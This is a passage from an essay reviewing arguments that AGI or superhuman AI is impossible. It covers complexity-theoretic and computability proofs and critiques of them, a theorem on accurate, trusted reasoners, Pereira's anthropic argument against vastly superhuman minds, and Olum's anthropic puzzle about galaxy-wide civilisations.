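Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a flaw in the proof. In the description of Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the first step of the reduction the learner receives strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, which are unrelated to human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour quickly might fail to learn from those strings, and then the reduction fails.

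The proof works only if the learner must cope with *any* distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time, which is how the paper's appendix defines it. The theorem then holds, but it means only that every fast learning method fails on some distributions, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. Guerzhoy gives the example of data from a cryptographic hash function, whose input nobody can feasibly recover from its output. No one has shown that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

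Guerzhoy also points out that nothing in the mathematics is specific to humans. If you replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in the ImageNet dataset", every step still goes through. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, yet neural networks have learned to do it. Someone might reply that they succeeded even though the problem is intractable, so he offers an even simpler task, deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same substitution would "prove" this intractable too, although a program can do it by averaging the pixel values.

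Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real problem is at least as hard as their idealised one, because they made everything easier for Ingenia. They did make the data cleaner and the pass mark lower, but they also required the learner to handle distributions it would never meet, which may make the idealised problem much harder than the real one.

### Hard in general, easy in the case at hand

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every fast method fails on some cases, but a fast method might still succeed on the cases people care about. Guerzhoy compares this with the satisfiability problem, which is like working out whether any guest list can meet a given set of conditions.

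Suppose you are choosing whom to invite from 100 people, and your family has made demands such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "leave out Bob or invite Carl". Deciding whether any guest list meets every demand is NP-hard if a demand can mention any number of people, and there are about 10^30 possible lists to try.

But suppose every demand mentions only two people. You can start by leaving out Ann. Then you have to invite Bob, which means you have to invite Carl, and so on, until no more decisions are forced or two of them contradict each other. If there's no contradiction, you can keep all those decisions, because every remaining demand concerns only people you haven't decided about. If there is one, you can try inviting Ann instead, and if that fails too, no list will work. You need at most two tries for each person. This method fails when a demand has three names, such as "invite Ann, Bob or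 Dana", because leaving out Ann still leaves you to choose between Bob and Dana.

Knowing that the general problem is NP-hard isn't enough to tell whether a particular guest list is difficult. You would have to look at the demands. Similarly, a proof that AGI is intractable would have to use some fact about human behaviour that makes that behaviour hard to learn, and the Ingenia Theorem doesn't use one.

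The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a similar pattern in practice, in which AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people expected if P turned out to equal NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Unlike those codes, ordinary language wasn't designed to be hard to work out. The essay *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities. That is too strong, because if codebreaking is as hard as cryptographers think, even a superhuman AI probably couldn't break a well-made code. But people can't break one either, so this limit doesn't stop an AI from being superhuman.

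### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested in the proof's defence that it allows only distributions that a computer can sample in polynomial time, not arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes very little. For example, it allows distributions in which people usually talk in ungrammatical gibberish.

A better defence starts from people's ability to follow algorithms. Van Rooij and colleagues think that a person with enough paper could in principle compute anything a computer can. If so, human behaviour includes the outputs of ciphers and hash functions, which nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every algorithm. He adds that learning might be much easier if the data include people's working on paper, and that the task becomes artificial if the data leave it out. Neither a machine nor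 a human observer could predict messages enciphered with a secret random key without seeing the key, but this isn't an interesting failure of intelligence.

The definition of the problem also weakens the defence. Ingenia's program has to beat chance on average over the situations in D, so it could fail completely on ciphers and still pass by doing well at conversation. To save the theorem, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that nearly all human behaviour is as hard to predict as a cipher, which is plainly false.

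Guerzhoy thinks a successful proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, which are a learner's tendencies to favour some patterns over others before it has seen any data. No learner does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, but some do much better on a particular problem. Convolutional neural networks, for instance, treat a shape much the same wherever it appears in an image. This suits photographs, because a cat can appear anywhere in them, but it would be useless for data in which a pattern's meaning depended entirely on its position.

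Guerzhoy allows that engineers may never find the right biases for human-level intelligence, and he doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that something can be possible in principle and still require far too much computation in practice, but they haven't shown that this is true of AGI.

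One test of any proof like this is whether it would also rule out humans. Children fail if a learner has to cope with every distribution, because they can't learn to predict the output of a hash function from examples, but they succeed if the learner only has to cope with human behaviour. Children do inherit a brain that evolution has already shaped. That brain gives them a very good inductive bias, but no theorem rules out engineers building a machine with one as good.

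Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, applies this test to the whole human species. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P does equal NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He would sooner doubt that P and NP differ than believe in such a fluke. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, but less of one to the Ingenia Theorem, which concerns learning from samples of human behaviour. Evolution had no such samples to learn from, so its success doesn't contradict the theorem, even if that success wasn't a fluke.

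### Proofs from novelty and from infinite choice

Other recent proofs don't depend on how much computation learning requires. In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) define AGI as the ability to be creative in some field in a way that unlocks previously unknown capabilities there. They claim to prove that no algorithm can show a capability it didn't already have, and they conclude that no AI can be truly creative in science, art, sport or any other field. They allow that an AI can combine and rearrange the capabilities it has.

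The argument depends on two meanings of "new". The definition requires something new *to the field*, while the theorem excludes things that are new *to the algorithm*. For example, every theorem that a program derives from the axioms of geometry is, in a sense, already present in its axioms and rules, but the program may derive one that no mathematician has thought of, which would be new to geometry. If "already present" covers everything a program could ever work out, the claim is true by definition and doesn't limit what the program can discover. If it covers only what the program can do at the start, programs that learn are counterexamples.

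Setting aside combinations doesn't help, because people also create things by combining what they have. *Hamlet* is an arrangement of letters, and nearly all of its words were in use before Shakespeare wrote it. If the brain works by computation, the theorem implies that Shakespeare wasn't creative either. Mappouras and Rossides could reply that the brain is not an algorithm, and they say that their result has implications for the origins of human intelligence. But they would need a separate argument about the brain, like the one Penrose tried to give.

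Another argument from 2025 is the "infinite choice barrier", proposed by the pseudonymous author ICBTheory. ICBTheory's *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* divides it into three parts, on computability, entropy and complexity.

The computability part concerns a machine that answers every question in an infinite range too large for any program to list. The claim is that whatever margin of error you allow, the machine will exceed it on some question. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have the property or none do). The proof then goes from this to the conclusion that no program can always be close to the best answer, which doesn't follow. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it prints "hello" on every input, but it is easy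 to write a program that does.

The theorem also sets a much higher standard than the accompanying definition of AGI, which requires a machine to do every cognitive task at least as well as humans do. The theorem's standard is near-perfect performance on every question in an infinite range. No human comes close to that, so a machine could fall short of it and still be an AGI. Defenders of the barrier say that people can make a decision where an algorithm would go on computing forever, though they admit the decision may be wrong. A machine with a time limit can also stop and give an answer that may be wrong. Defenders also say that a machine can't form a concept that lies outside its fixed set of symbols, so one that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at Einstein's idea that time is relative. But Einstein's idea didn't require new symbols, since he explained it with the ordinary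 alphabet and existing mathematical notation.

The entropy part concerns quantities with such extreme outliers that they have no finite average. Learning their average is indeed hopeless, but people and machines can both estimate their median.

The complexity part of ICBTheory's argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can print it. Most long strings are incompressible, and ICBTheory argues that most real-world problems are too. But a person can't find a useful pattern in an incompressible string either, because it has none. If most real-world problems were incompressible, we couldn't solve them ourselves.

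### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A proof of a real limit on AI doesn't necessarily show that AGI is impossible. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) separates theorems about intractability from theorems about trade-offs, where several desirable properties can't all hold at once. Arrow's theorem, for instance, shows that no voting system can have every property on a short list of desirable ones.

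Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner at the same time. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. A human-level reasoner has some chance of solving *every* problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

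The simplest version of the proof concerns a system that checks whether programs always stop. A program G runs this system on G itself. If the system answers that G always stops, G runs forever. If the system gives any other answer, G stops at once. An accurate system can't answer that G always stops, because G would then run forever. So it gives another answer, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove by this reasoning that G stops, but the system itself has to answer "don't know".

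This resembles Lucas's argument, but Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to show that humans can do something no AI can. Their proof works only for people who are entitled to assume that the system is accurate, and Lucas's critics say we can't assume this about a machine as complex as a mind. They also show that the problem remains if a system gives probabilities that only have to be within 0.25 of the truth. For any such system that always finishes its work, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time, but the system never gives an answer about it.

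The theorem does not rule out an AGI that makes an occasional mistake, as people do, or one that nobody assumes to be accurate. A system could also fail on a few peculiar problems like G and still be an AGI, since AGI only has to match humans in *virtually* all cognitive tasks. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

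Humans don't pass this test either. Suppose Alice is a mathematician who never makes a false claim, and her friends know it. Someone writes a program that asks her whether it will stop, then runs forever if she says yes and stops if she says anything else. Alice can't truthfully say yes, but her friends can prove that the program will stop, so by this definition she is not a human-level reasoner.

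## Pereira's anthropic argument against superhuman AI

Toby Pereira's 2017 argument starts from the observation that we are human, not from any claim about what computers can compute or learn. Pereira asks how likely that observation would be if vast artificial minds were on their way. Answering this requires a rule for reasoning from one's own existence. He introduces a new one to solve a puzzle about animals, then applies it to machines.

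### The puzzle about animals

If you follow the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and count every animal with any experience as an observer, nearly all the observers you might have been are tiny. *What's alive right now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a rough figure of 10 billion nematodes, which are mostly microscopic worms, for every human alive. If worms count, the chance of drawing a human is at most about one in 10 billion. The chance is still tiny if you sample observer-moments instead of whole lives, because there are about 10 billion worms for each person at any given moment.

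An unlikely observation isn't always a problem. Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, asks why he was born in Australia when China has about 50 times as many people. It would be absurd to conclude that Chinese people aren't conscious. About 80% of people are not Chinese, so it isn't surprising that he isn't either, and his birth in Australia only seems odd if you single out that country afterwards.

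Standish asks about body mass because the answer doesn't depend on how people draw borders or classify species. Small animals are far more common than large ones, and he estimates that the number of animals of a given mass is inversely proportional to the mass raised to the power 3/2. The chance that a randomly chosen conscious animal weighs more than 10 kg is then one over the square root of (10 kg ÷ the smallest conscious animal's mass). If the smallest is a worm of about a millionth of a gram, the ratio is 10^10 and the chance is 1 in 100,000. Standish concludes that the vast majority of animals are not conscious. He doesn't extend this conclusion to mammals, because if the smallest conscious animal is a two-gram shrew, the chance is about 1 in 70, which he considers not low enough to rule out that all mammals are conscious.

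This argument reaches a conclusion about the inner life of worms without examining them, whereas biologists usually start by studying the animals. *Consciousness* (2014) points out that the human brain's genes, synapses and cells are similar to those of many other species, and infers that all mammals probably have some experience. It says the case is harder to make for animals less closely related to us, so Standish's conclusion about worms could still be right.

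### Weighting experience by the size of the mind

Pereira keeps animals in the reference class but changes how the sampling works. Under his Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSSA), you treat your present observer-moment as a random draw from what he calls consciousness-space-time, which is all experience in every place and at every time. Larger minds carry proportionally more weight in this draw, where "larger" refers to how much a mind takes in and does, not to its physical size.

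Suppose a human mind is a trillion times the size of a worm's. The 10 billion worms for each person together have only a hundredth of that person's weight, so if worms were the only other animals, the chance of being human would be about 99%. The worms may still have some experience, but so little that it isn't surprising that you aren't one.

The physicist Don Page had already suggested something similar. In *Sensible Quantum Mechanics* (1995), he gave conscious perceptions different weights and held that ours are likely to be typical after accounting for those weights. In *Mindless Sensationalism* (2001), he speculated that more intelligent brains have more weight, which could explain why you are not an insect.

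Pereira suggests that integrated information might measure the size of a mind. The measure comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, and is roughly how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts would do separately. A camera sensor with a million light detectors scores close to zero because the detectors don't affect one another, so cutting the sensor in half wouldn't change what either half does. The parts of a human brain constantly affect one another, so it should score highly. But nobody can calculate the figure for a whole brain, so we can't yet use it to check whether humans are typical.

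Neurons are easier to count, and they give a rough test. The best-studied nematode has 302 and a human has about 86 billion, so if weight is proportional to neurons, one person counts for as much as 285 million worms. But there are 10 billion worms per person, so together they still outweigh the person by 35 to 1. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there* (2018) estimates that all living humans have about 6.3 × 10^20 neurons, out of 10^23 to 10^24 on Earth. On those figures, the chance of being human is between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 160. The chance is higher if only vertebrates count. *Vertebrate neuron counts* (Fabiano, 2023) estimates that humans have 4% of vertebrate neurons and fish have 91.3%.

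Those figures cover only animals alive now, whereas SSSSA samples from all of time. Eukaryote Writes Blog also estimates that the history of life contains at least 10^32 neuron-years (one neuron alive for one year). Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. With 86 billion neurons each and an average life of perhaps 25 years, they account for about 2 × 10^23 neuron-years, or no more than about two billionths of the total.

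Weighting by neurons therefore helps a great deal but doesn't make humans typical. Pereira needs a measure that grows faster than the number of neurons, and integrated information might. If weight were proportional to the square of the neuron count, living humans would outweigh living nematodes by about 8 million to 1, but the fish of the past few hundred million years would still outweigh all the humans so far by thousands to one. For us to be typical, either the measure would have to favour large brains even more steeply or minds like ours would need a very long future. Nobody has independent evidence for so steep a measure, and at present the best reason to believe in it is that it would make us typical, which is what Pereira wants it to explain.

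The puzzle about animals has other solutions, which have different consequences for machines. If Standish is right that most animals have no experience, weighting observers equally works tolerably well and SSSSA is unnecessary. SSSSA might give a single enormous artificial mind more weight than everyone who has ever lived, but with equal weights that mind counts as one observer among many billions of people, and you would hardly expect to be it. A person who accepts sampling can therefore resist Pereira's conclusion by adopting Standish's solution.

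### The argument about machines

The rule that makes worms negligible would make us negligible too if minds far larger than ours were common. Pereira's argument is about AI++, Chalmers's term for machines that exceed us by at least as much as we exceed mice. It has three premises, which amount to the following:

1. If we create one AI++, we (or the machines) will go on to create many.
2. If there are many AI++s, they will dominate consciousness-space-time, which means that they will have nearly all the experience there ever is.
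3. By SSSSA, our own experience is probably fairly typical, so AI++s probably do not dominate consciousness-space-time.

Therefore, we will probably not create AI++.

Pereira considers a future in which the first AI++ keeps enlarging itself and nobody builds another. Premise 1 is then false as stated, but the conclusion still holds, because one gigantic mind could have nearly all the experience, just as a billion smaller ones could. He also argues that even a few AI++s might come to dominate by outlasting people and animals, who are more fragile.

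The following illustration shows how strong the argument is if one accepts the rule. Compare two possible histories of the world. In the first, human-like minds have half of all experience, weighted by size, and in the second they have a millionth, with AI++s having nearly all the rest. Suppose you begin with even odds. Under SSSSA, the chance of finding yourself human is 1/2 in the first history and 1/1,000,000 in the second, so

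new odds = (1 to 1) × (1/2 ÷ 1/1,000,000) = 500,000 to 1

against the history full of AI++s. Its probability has fallen from 50% to about 0.0002%.

The figures are invented, and the result is strong only because human-like minds have such a small share of all experience in the second history. If they had a tenth of it, the odds would be only 5 to 1. The starting odds also matter, since someone who began at a billion to one in favour of the second history would still favour it by 2,000 to 1. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the odds do not shift if the two histories contain the same number of humans.

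Counting animals also weakens the evidence against AI++s. Suppose that human-like minds have 1 unit of experience, animals have 999, and AI++s would have a million. Without AI++s, the human share is 1 in 1,000. With them it is about 1 in a million, so finding yourself human counts against AI++s by a factor of about 1,000. If there were no animals, the factor would be about a million. The update only compares how untypical humans are in the two histories, so it doesn't require them to be typical. But the evidence counts strongly against AI++s only if they would have more experience than humans and animals combined. The neuron counts cast doubt on the claim that Pereira's rule makes humans typical, but they only partly undermine his argument, because a version that only compared histories would not need that claim.

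A common objection is that somebody has to be early. If AI++s do come to dominate, the people who lived before them could have used Pereira's argument and reached a false conclusion. This is true, and any argument from probability misleads people in an improbable position. Pereira answers with Leslie's emeralds, where people in the small early group would also be wrong to bet that they are in the later century, yet making that bet is the better policy. But the later group in that story is part of a settled plan, whereas the existence of AI++s is in dispute.

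Alexey Turchin, who compiled *The Table of Sampling Assumptions in Anthropics*, says that SSSSA explains "why I am not an ant" and that its consequence is "Superintelligence is impossible, or I will be it." "Impossible" is much too strong, because our being human can make a future full of AI++s improbable but can't show that any law of nature or mathematics forbids one.

### What he leaves open

Pereira doesn't say whether extinction, difficulty or something else prevents AI++. We couldn't tell which from his argument, because each would leave the world without AI++s and so make it equally unsurprising that we are human.

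As a second illustration, again with invented starting figures, suppose that human-like minds have a millionth of all experience if AI++s come to dominate and half of it otherwise.

| What happens | Probability before the argument | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| We die out before building AI++ | 10% | 18% |
| AI++ proves too hard to build | 30% | 55% |
| We could build AI++ but decide not to | 10% | 18% |
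| We build a few AI++s, which never dominate | 5% | 9% |
| AI++s come to dominate | 45% | less than 0.001% |

The argument almost eliminates the last possibility and redistributes its 45% among the others in proportion to their initial probabilities. Someone who accepts it should therefore think extinction nearly twice as likely as before, so it should not comfort anyone whose main objection to AI++ is that it might kill us all. It also gives engineers no reason to think that any particular approach will fail.

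The probability that we ever create AI++ falls from 50% to 9% in the table, but this depends heavily on the fourth row. If the initial 50% had been divided equally between a few AI++s and dominant AI++s, the probability would have fallen only to 33%. SSSSA directly lowers the probability of dominance, but it lowers the probability of creation only to the extent that premises 1 and 2 are true and creating AI++ would therefore lead to dominance. Pereira calls premise 1 fairly plausible but allows that it could fail in ways he hasn't considered.

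### The road, and human-level AI

Pereira argues that we should also become less confident that anybody will build human-level AI, even though minds at our own level wouldn't make us atypical. He compares this to learning that a road is less than 100 miles long, which makes it less likely that the road is at least 10 miles long, because every road you have ruled out is longer than 10 miles.

If 40 of 100 roads are shorter than 10 miles, 40 are between 10 and 100 miles, and 20 are longer, a road chosen at random has a 60% chance of being at least 10 miles long. Learning that it is under 100 miles leaves 80 possible roads, 40 of which are at least 10 miles long, so the chance falls to 50%.

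Human-level AI is a stage on the way to AI++, just as every 100-mile road passes the 10-mile mark. If *h* is the probability that we reach human-level AI and *s* is the probability that we reach AI++, then the probability of human-level AI, given that we never reach AI++, is

(*h* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

With *h* at 80% and *s* at 50%, this comes to 60%. If *h* is 99% and *s* stays at 50%, it comes to 98%. So the argument barely lowers the confidence of someone who is already nearly certain that human-level AI is coming. That person should instead conclude that progress will probably stop somewhere between human level and AI++. Pereira says that the road example gives no absolute probability for human-level AI, and that one could still put it above 50%.

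The same reasoning applies to machines that are superhuman but far short of AI++, since they are also steps toward it. Pereira's argument lowers their probability only indirectly, by an amount that depends on how likely they were to lead to AI++.

### Would AI++s simulate people like us?

A civilisation with AI++s would have enormous computing power and might use much of it to simulate people. Human-like minds could then have a reasonable share of all experience even if AI++s existed, so our being human would be no evidence against AI++s. Pereira treats this idea, familiar from Bostrom's simulation argument, as a challenge to premise 1.

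Pereira answers that a computer can't perform more operations in a given period by running a simulation than it could otherwise. A modern PC can emulate a computer from the 1980s, but it can't emulate itself at full speed while also doing everything else it does. Nor can a computer simulate the room it's in, in full detail and in real time, because the simulation would have to include the computer and the simulation it's running, and so on without end. A simulated universe must therefore be simpler than the universe that contains it, or run more slowly. Simulations inside simulations have even less computing power, so Pereira expects each level to contain fewer conscious minds than the one above.

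He admits one exception. A simulation could contain more conscious beings than the world outside the simulation if it used most of its computing power for the beings and very little for their surroundings. But he thinks such beings would probably have a rather impoverished existence, without much of a world around them, and that we have no reason to believe we are among them.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. The limit on operations restricts the total amount of experience a computer can produce, but the argument depends on how that total is divided between AI++s and people. If the owners of all the computers used half the operations for simulated people and half for AI++s, the people might well have about half the experience. Nothing about computing forces the owners to give people a smaller share. The people's lives wouldn't have to be impoverished either, since a program could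 fill in the details of a distant mountain only when somebody looked at it through a telescope.

Pereira could give a better answer by using his own rule. To make humans outweigh worms and fish, he needs a measure of mental size that grows faster than the number of neurons. On such a measure, one integrated mind has more weight than a billion separate simulated people using the same total resources. AI++s could then dominate even with a small share of the computing power. This answer is only as strong as the evidence for the measure, and it depends on AI++s being highly integrated.

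Future machines may have little interest in simulating people, in which case the objection fails for a simpler reason, but nobody knows what such machines would want. Someone who gives simulations a probability of, say, 20% should keep a corresponding part of their belief that AI++s will exist. After the update, this part will carry much more weight, as the fourth row of the table did.

### Created and dominant

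The argument is much weaker against machines that are only somewhat better than us. Suppose engineers build a thousand AIs, each with a mind twice the size of a human's, and run them alongside 8 billion people. The AIs would have about one part in 4 million of the combined experience. You would be almost as likely to find yourself human as you would be without the AIs, so being human is almost no evidence against them. Yet each AI may exceed the best humans in virtually every cognitive task and so count as superhuman.

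Pereira's argument is about the size of minds, and AIs with minds twice the size of ours wouldn't make ours unusually small. If a trillion of these AIs ran for a million years, they would have far more experience than people, and you could ask why you aren't one of them. But that would be a question about why you are biological rather than why your mind is so small.

The argument also covers the whole universe, and any others that exist, not only Earth. Pereira concludes that too few of the species that reach our level of intelligence develop AI++ for it to dominate. How few depends on how much experience AI++s would have. Suppose each species has one unit of experience of its own, and any species that builds AI++ adds a million units of machine experience.

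| Species that build AI++ | Share of experience that is human-like |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 2 |

On these figures, human-like minds have a large share only if about one species in a million, or fewer, builds AI++, because one species that builds it has as much effect on the share as a million that don't. If we have no special reason to think that we are the exception, our own chance of building it should be correspondingly small. This makes the argument more powerful than one about Earth alone, but also harder to believe. The obstacle must stop nearly every species in the universe, including those with bodies, histories and politics quite unlike ours, so extinction through one particular kind of war is unlikely to be universal enough.

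The argument also applies only to machines that have experiences. Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so an AI++ in his sense could transform the world without having any experiences, and our being human would be no evidence against it. Pereira thinks AI++s would probably be conscious and rejects Searle's argument to the contrary. But one can instead infer from our being human that the machines aren't conscious, as *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* does for a future in which AI escapes human control. Page suggested in 2001 that intelligent machines might vastly outnumber people while producing much less experience than human brains do.

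## Why we do not find ourselves in a galaxy-wide civilisation

Pereira asks why our minds aren't larger. The physicist Ken Olum had already asked why our civilisation isn't larger, in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004). If some civilisations have spread across whole galaxies, they contain far more people than ours does, so a randomly chosen person would almost certainly live in one of them. The paper doesn't mention artificial intelligence, and Pereira doesn't cite Olum, but the two arguments have the same form. Olum's is a cleaner test of this kind of reasoning because it requires no theory of consciousness and no way of measuring minds.

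### One person in a hundred million

Olum uses the Self-Sampling Assumption and counts only observers who exist now. Our galaxy has about 10^11 stars. If 1% of them have a planet that people could settle, there are 10^9 such planets. If each has roughly as many people as Earth, which he rounds to 10^10, a civilisation that fills the galaxy has 10^19 people. Some stars like the Sun formed billions of years before it did, and filling a galaxy should take much less than a billion years, so older civilisations have had plenty of time to do so.

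He then supposes that 90% of existing civilisations are small, like ours, and 10% fill a galaxy. He considers this cautious, because a civilisation should pass through our stage quickly and then either die out or grow. For every ten civilisations,

share of people in small ones = (9 × 10^10) ÷ (10^19 + 9 × 10^10) ≈ 10^-8

Only about one person in a hundred million lives in a small civilisation, and we are among those who do. Scientists would normally reject a theory that made their observations this improbable.

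Our position would be even stranger if some civilisations grew larger than a galaxy. One that spread as far as physics allows might fill 10^7 large galaxies, and if more than one in 10^7 galaxy-wide civilisations spread that far, most people would live in civilisations of that size. A civilisation could also collect most of its stars' energy. An Earth-like planet catches only about a billionth of its star's light, so each star might support a billion times as many people as such a planet does.

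### Why luck is not an answer

If the universe contained only a few civilisations, it might happen to contain no large ones. But Olum points out that if a tenth of civilisations become large, this is likely only if there are no more than about ten civilisations in the entire universe. Most cosmologists think the universe is much too big to contain so few.

The theory of inflation implies an even larger universe. It says that the early universe expanded extremely fast, driven by an unstable state called false vacuum. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin explain in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that in nearly all versions of the theory, false vacuum grows faster than it decays, so inflation never stops everywhere, and the part of the universe where we live is infinitely large. Quantum mechanics allows only a finite number of distinct histories in a region of a given size over a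 given time. With infinitely many regions developing independently, every history with a nonzero probability happens infinitely often. If the laws of physics permit galaxy-wide civilisations, there are infinitely many of them.

There are infinitely many large civilisations and infinitely many small ones, so we can't find the share that are large by dividing one infinity by another. Knobe and colleagues instead count the civilisations inside a large sphere. As the sphere grows, the share that are large approaches the probability that a civilisation becomes large, so the share can be tiny only if that probability is tiny.

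Gato-Rivera (2006), in *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World*, objects that an infinite universe is irrelevant because nobody from another galaxy could reach us. That would be a good reply to the question of why no aliens have visited, but Olum's argument only requires distant civilisations to contain people we might have been, whether or not they can reach us.

### Ways out

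One could sample civilisations instead of people. If our civilisation is a random draw from all civilisations, it had a 90% chance of being small, so its size needs no explanation. Olum replies that counting groups gives the wrong answer elsewhere. Dwarf galaxies outnumber large ones, but nobody is surprised that we live in a large one, since large galaxies have most of the stars. He also imagines dividing thousands of volunteers into equal numbers of groups of 10 and groups of 1,000. A volunteer's chance of being in a small group is 10/1,010, or about 1%, and discussing it with the rest of the group doesn't change that. This is convincing about the volunteers, but they existed before they were assigned to groups, whereas we didn't exist before we belonged to a civilisation. The example therefore won't persuade someone who doubts that we are a random draw from anything.

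Another possibility is that hardly any civilisations grow large. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached this conclusion in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Treating himself as a random intelligent observer, he reasoned that there is a 95% chance we are not in the first or last 2.5% of our species' history. If our species is 200,000 years old, this gives it a total lifespan of between 205,000 and 8 million years. He also judged that we are unlikely to colonise the galaxy. He added that if a supercivilisation could accumulate infinitely many observers, the fraction of civilisations that become one must go to zero, because otherwise people living on their home planet would be an infinitesimal minority.

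Knobe and colleagues call a similar conclusion "universal doomsday". They argue that in an infinite universe, your birth rank is evidence that long-lived civilisations are rare in general, but not evidence about your own civilisation in particular, because every civilisation, short-lived or long-lived, contains one person with that rank. On their view, it gives you more reason to worry that solar systems like ours usually have a dangerous number of asteroids, but no more reason to worry about any particular asteroid.

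Olum is not satisfied with the explanation that large civilisations are rare. For most people to live in small civilisations, no more than about one civilisation in a billion can be large. War, natural disasters, a technological mistake or lack of interest might each keep many civilisations small, but he finds it hard to believe that they do so for all but one in a billion. The doomsday argument implies that something does, but doesn't identify what.

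Perhaps advanced civilisations are enormous but contain few individuals. One mind per planet would give a galaxy only 10^9 observers, a tenth of the number Olum assigns to Earth. Or perhaps their members are so unlike us that they don't belong in our reference class. Olum answers that a civilisation could spread across its galaxy while its members stayed much as they were. That may be unlikely, but it doesn't seem as unlikely as one in a billion. The first explanation also fails if we follow Pereira in giving larger minds more weight. If each planet-sized mind counts as much as ten billion people, the galaxy regains its original weight.

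Gato-Rivera suggests that we do live in a galaxy-wide civilisation, which leaves us alone and hides from us. But Olum points out that we would still be unusual in *seeming* to live in a small one, unless the larger civilisation were also hidden from a large part of the galaxy's population. Gato-Rivera accepts that we are unusual, which amounts to giving up the assumption that we are typical, on which the puzzle depends.

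Olum thinks the best available explanation may be a combination of factors. Perhaps 10% of civilisations survive nuclear war, 10% of those survive nanotechnology, 10% of those still consist of separate individuals, and 10% of those choose to colonise. Nine such factors would reduce the share to one in a billion. He calls this "somewhat of a stretch", but fewer factors would be needed if each were more severe. Five that each let through 1.6% would give about the same share.

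### Is it too early?

Ćirković, in *Too Early?*, replies that large civilisations are rare only so far. The universe used to be more hostile to life. It had fewer of the heavy elements that rocky planets are made of, and more gamma-ray bursts, explosions that could destroy life across much of a galaxy. He writes the probability that a small civilisation has become large by time *t* as

p(t) = p₀ × [1 − exp(−t ÷ τ)]

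Here *t* is the time since the galaxy formed, p₀ is the probability of becoming large once conditions are good, and τ measures how long the universe takes to become hospitable. When *t* is much shorter than τ, the part in square brackets is roughly t ÷ τ. If τ is long enough, almost no civilisation has become large yet.

Ćirković doesn't work out how long τ must be, but Olum's numbers make this easy to calculate. A large civilisation has 10^9 times as many people as a small one, so half of all people live in small civilisations when about one civilisation in 10^9 is large. With p₀ at 1/10,

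t ÷ τ ≈ 10^-9 ÷ 10^-1 = 10^-8

The galaxy is roughly 10^10 years old, so τ must be at least about 10^18 years, or a hundred million times the galaxy's age. The changes Ćirković describes happened over billions of years. If τ were 10^10 years, the share of large civilisations would be 6% instead of 10%, which hardly changes the puzzle.

He also allows for several barriers, each with its own τ, and this helps a great deal. Suppose there are eight independent barriers, each with a τ of 10^11 years, ten times the elapsed time. Each one multiplies the probability by about 0.095, and

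0.1 × 0.095^8 ≈ 7 × 10^-10

which is just low enough. But these have to be barriers between our stage and a galaxy-wide civilisation. Ćirković's examples include the steps from simple to complex life and from complex life to intelligence, and barriers there make small civilisations rare too, so they needn't change the ratio.

Slow early steps would solve the puzzle if they delayed nearly every civilisation until very recently, so that none had time to spread. Ćirković mentions one such proposal, in which galaxy-wide catastrophes repeatedly set back progress towards civilisation. But the timing would have to be remarkably exact. Gato-Rivera cites estimates that a civilisation could colonise a galaxy in 5 to 50 million years. If a tenth of the civilisations that have had enough time do so, only one civilisation in 10^8 can have had enough time. Yet by Ćirković's figures, half of the Earth-like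 planets in our galaxy are more than about 6.4 billion years old, nearly 2 billion years older than Earth.

The reply also works only if we sample from observers alive now. Ćirković defends this restriction by saying that we know which epoch we live in and should use that knowledge. Olum thinks it is reasonable to include people of all times, and notes that this makes the puzzle worse, because expanding civilisations will go on expanding. Pereira's rule also samples from all times, so it already counts the large civilisations of the future, and the fact that they haven't formed yet doesn't explain why we aren't in one.

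### Starting without knowing the share

The figure of one in a hundred million is based on the assumption that a tenth of civilisations are large. Someone with no firm view about this share could lower their estimate of it. In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Gerig (2012) argued that Knobe and colleagues should have applied Bayes's rule to theories about what the share is, rather than to the share itself. He then did this calculation for two such theories.

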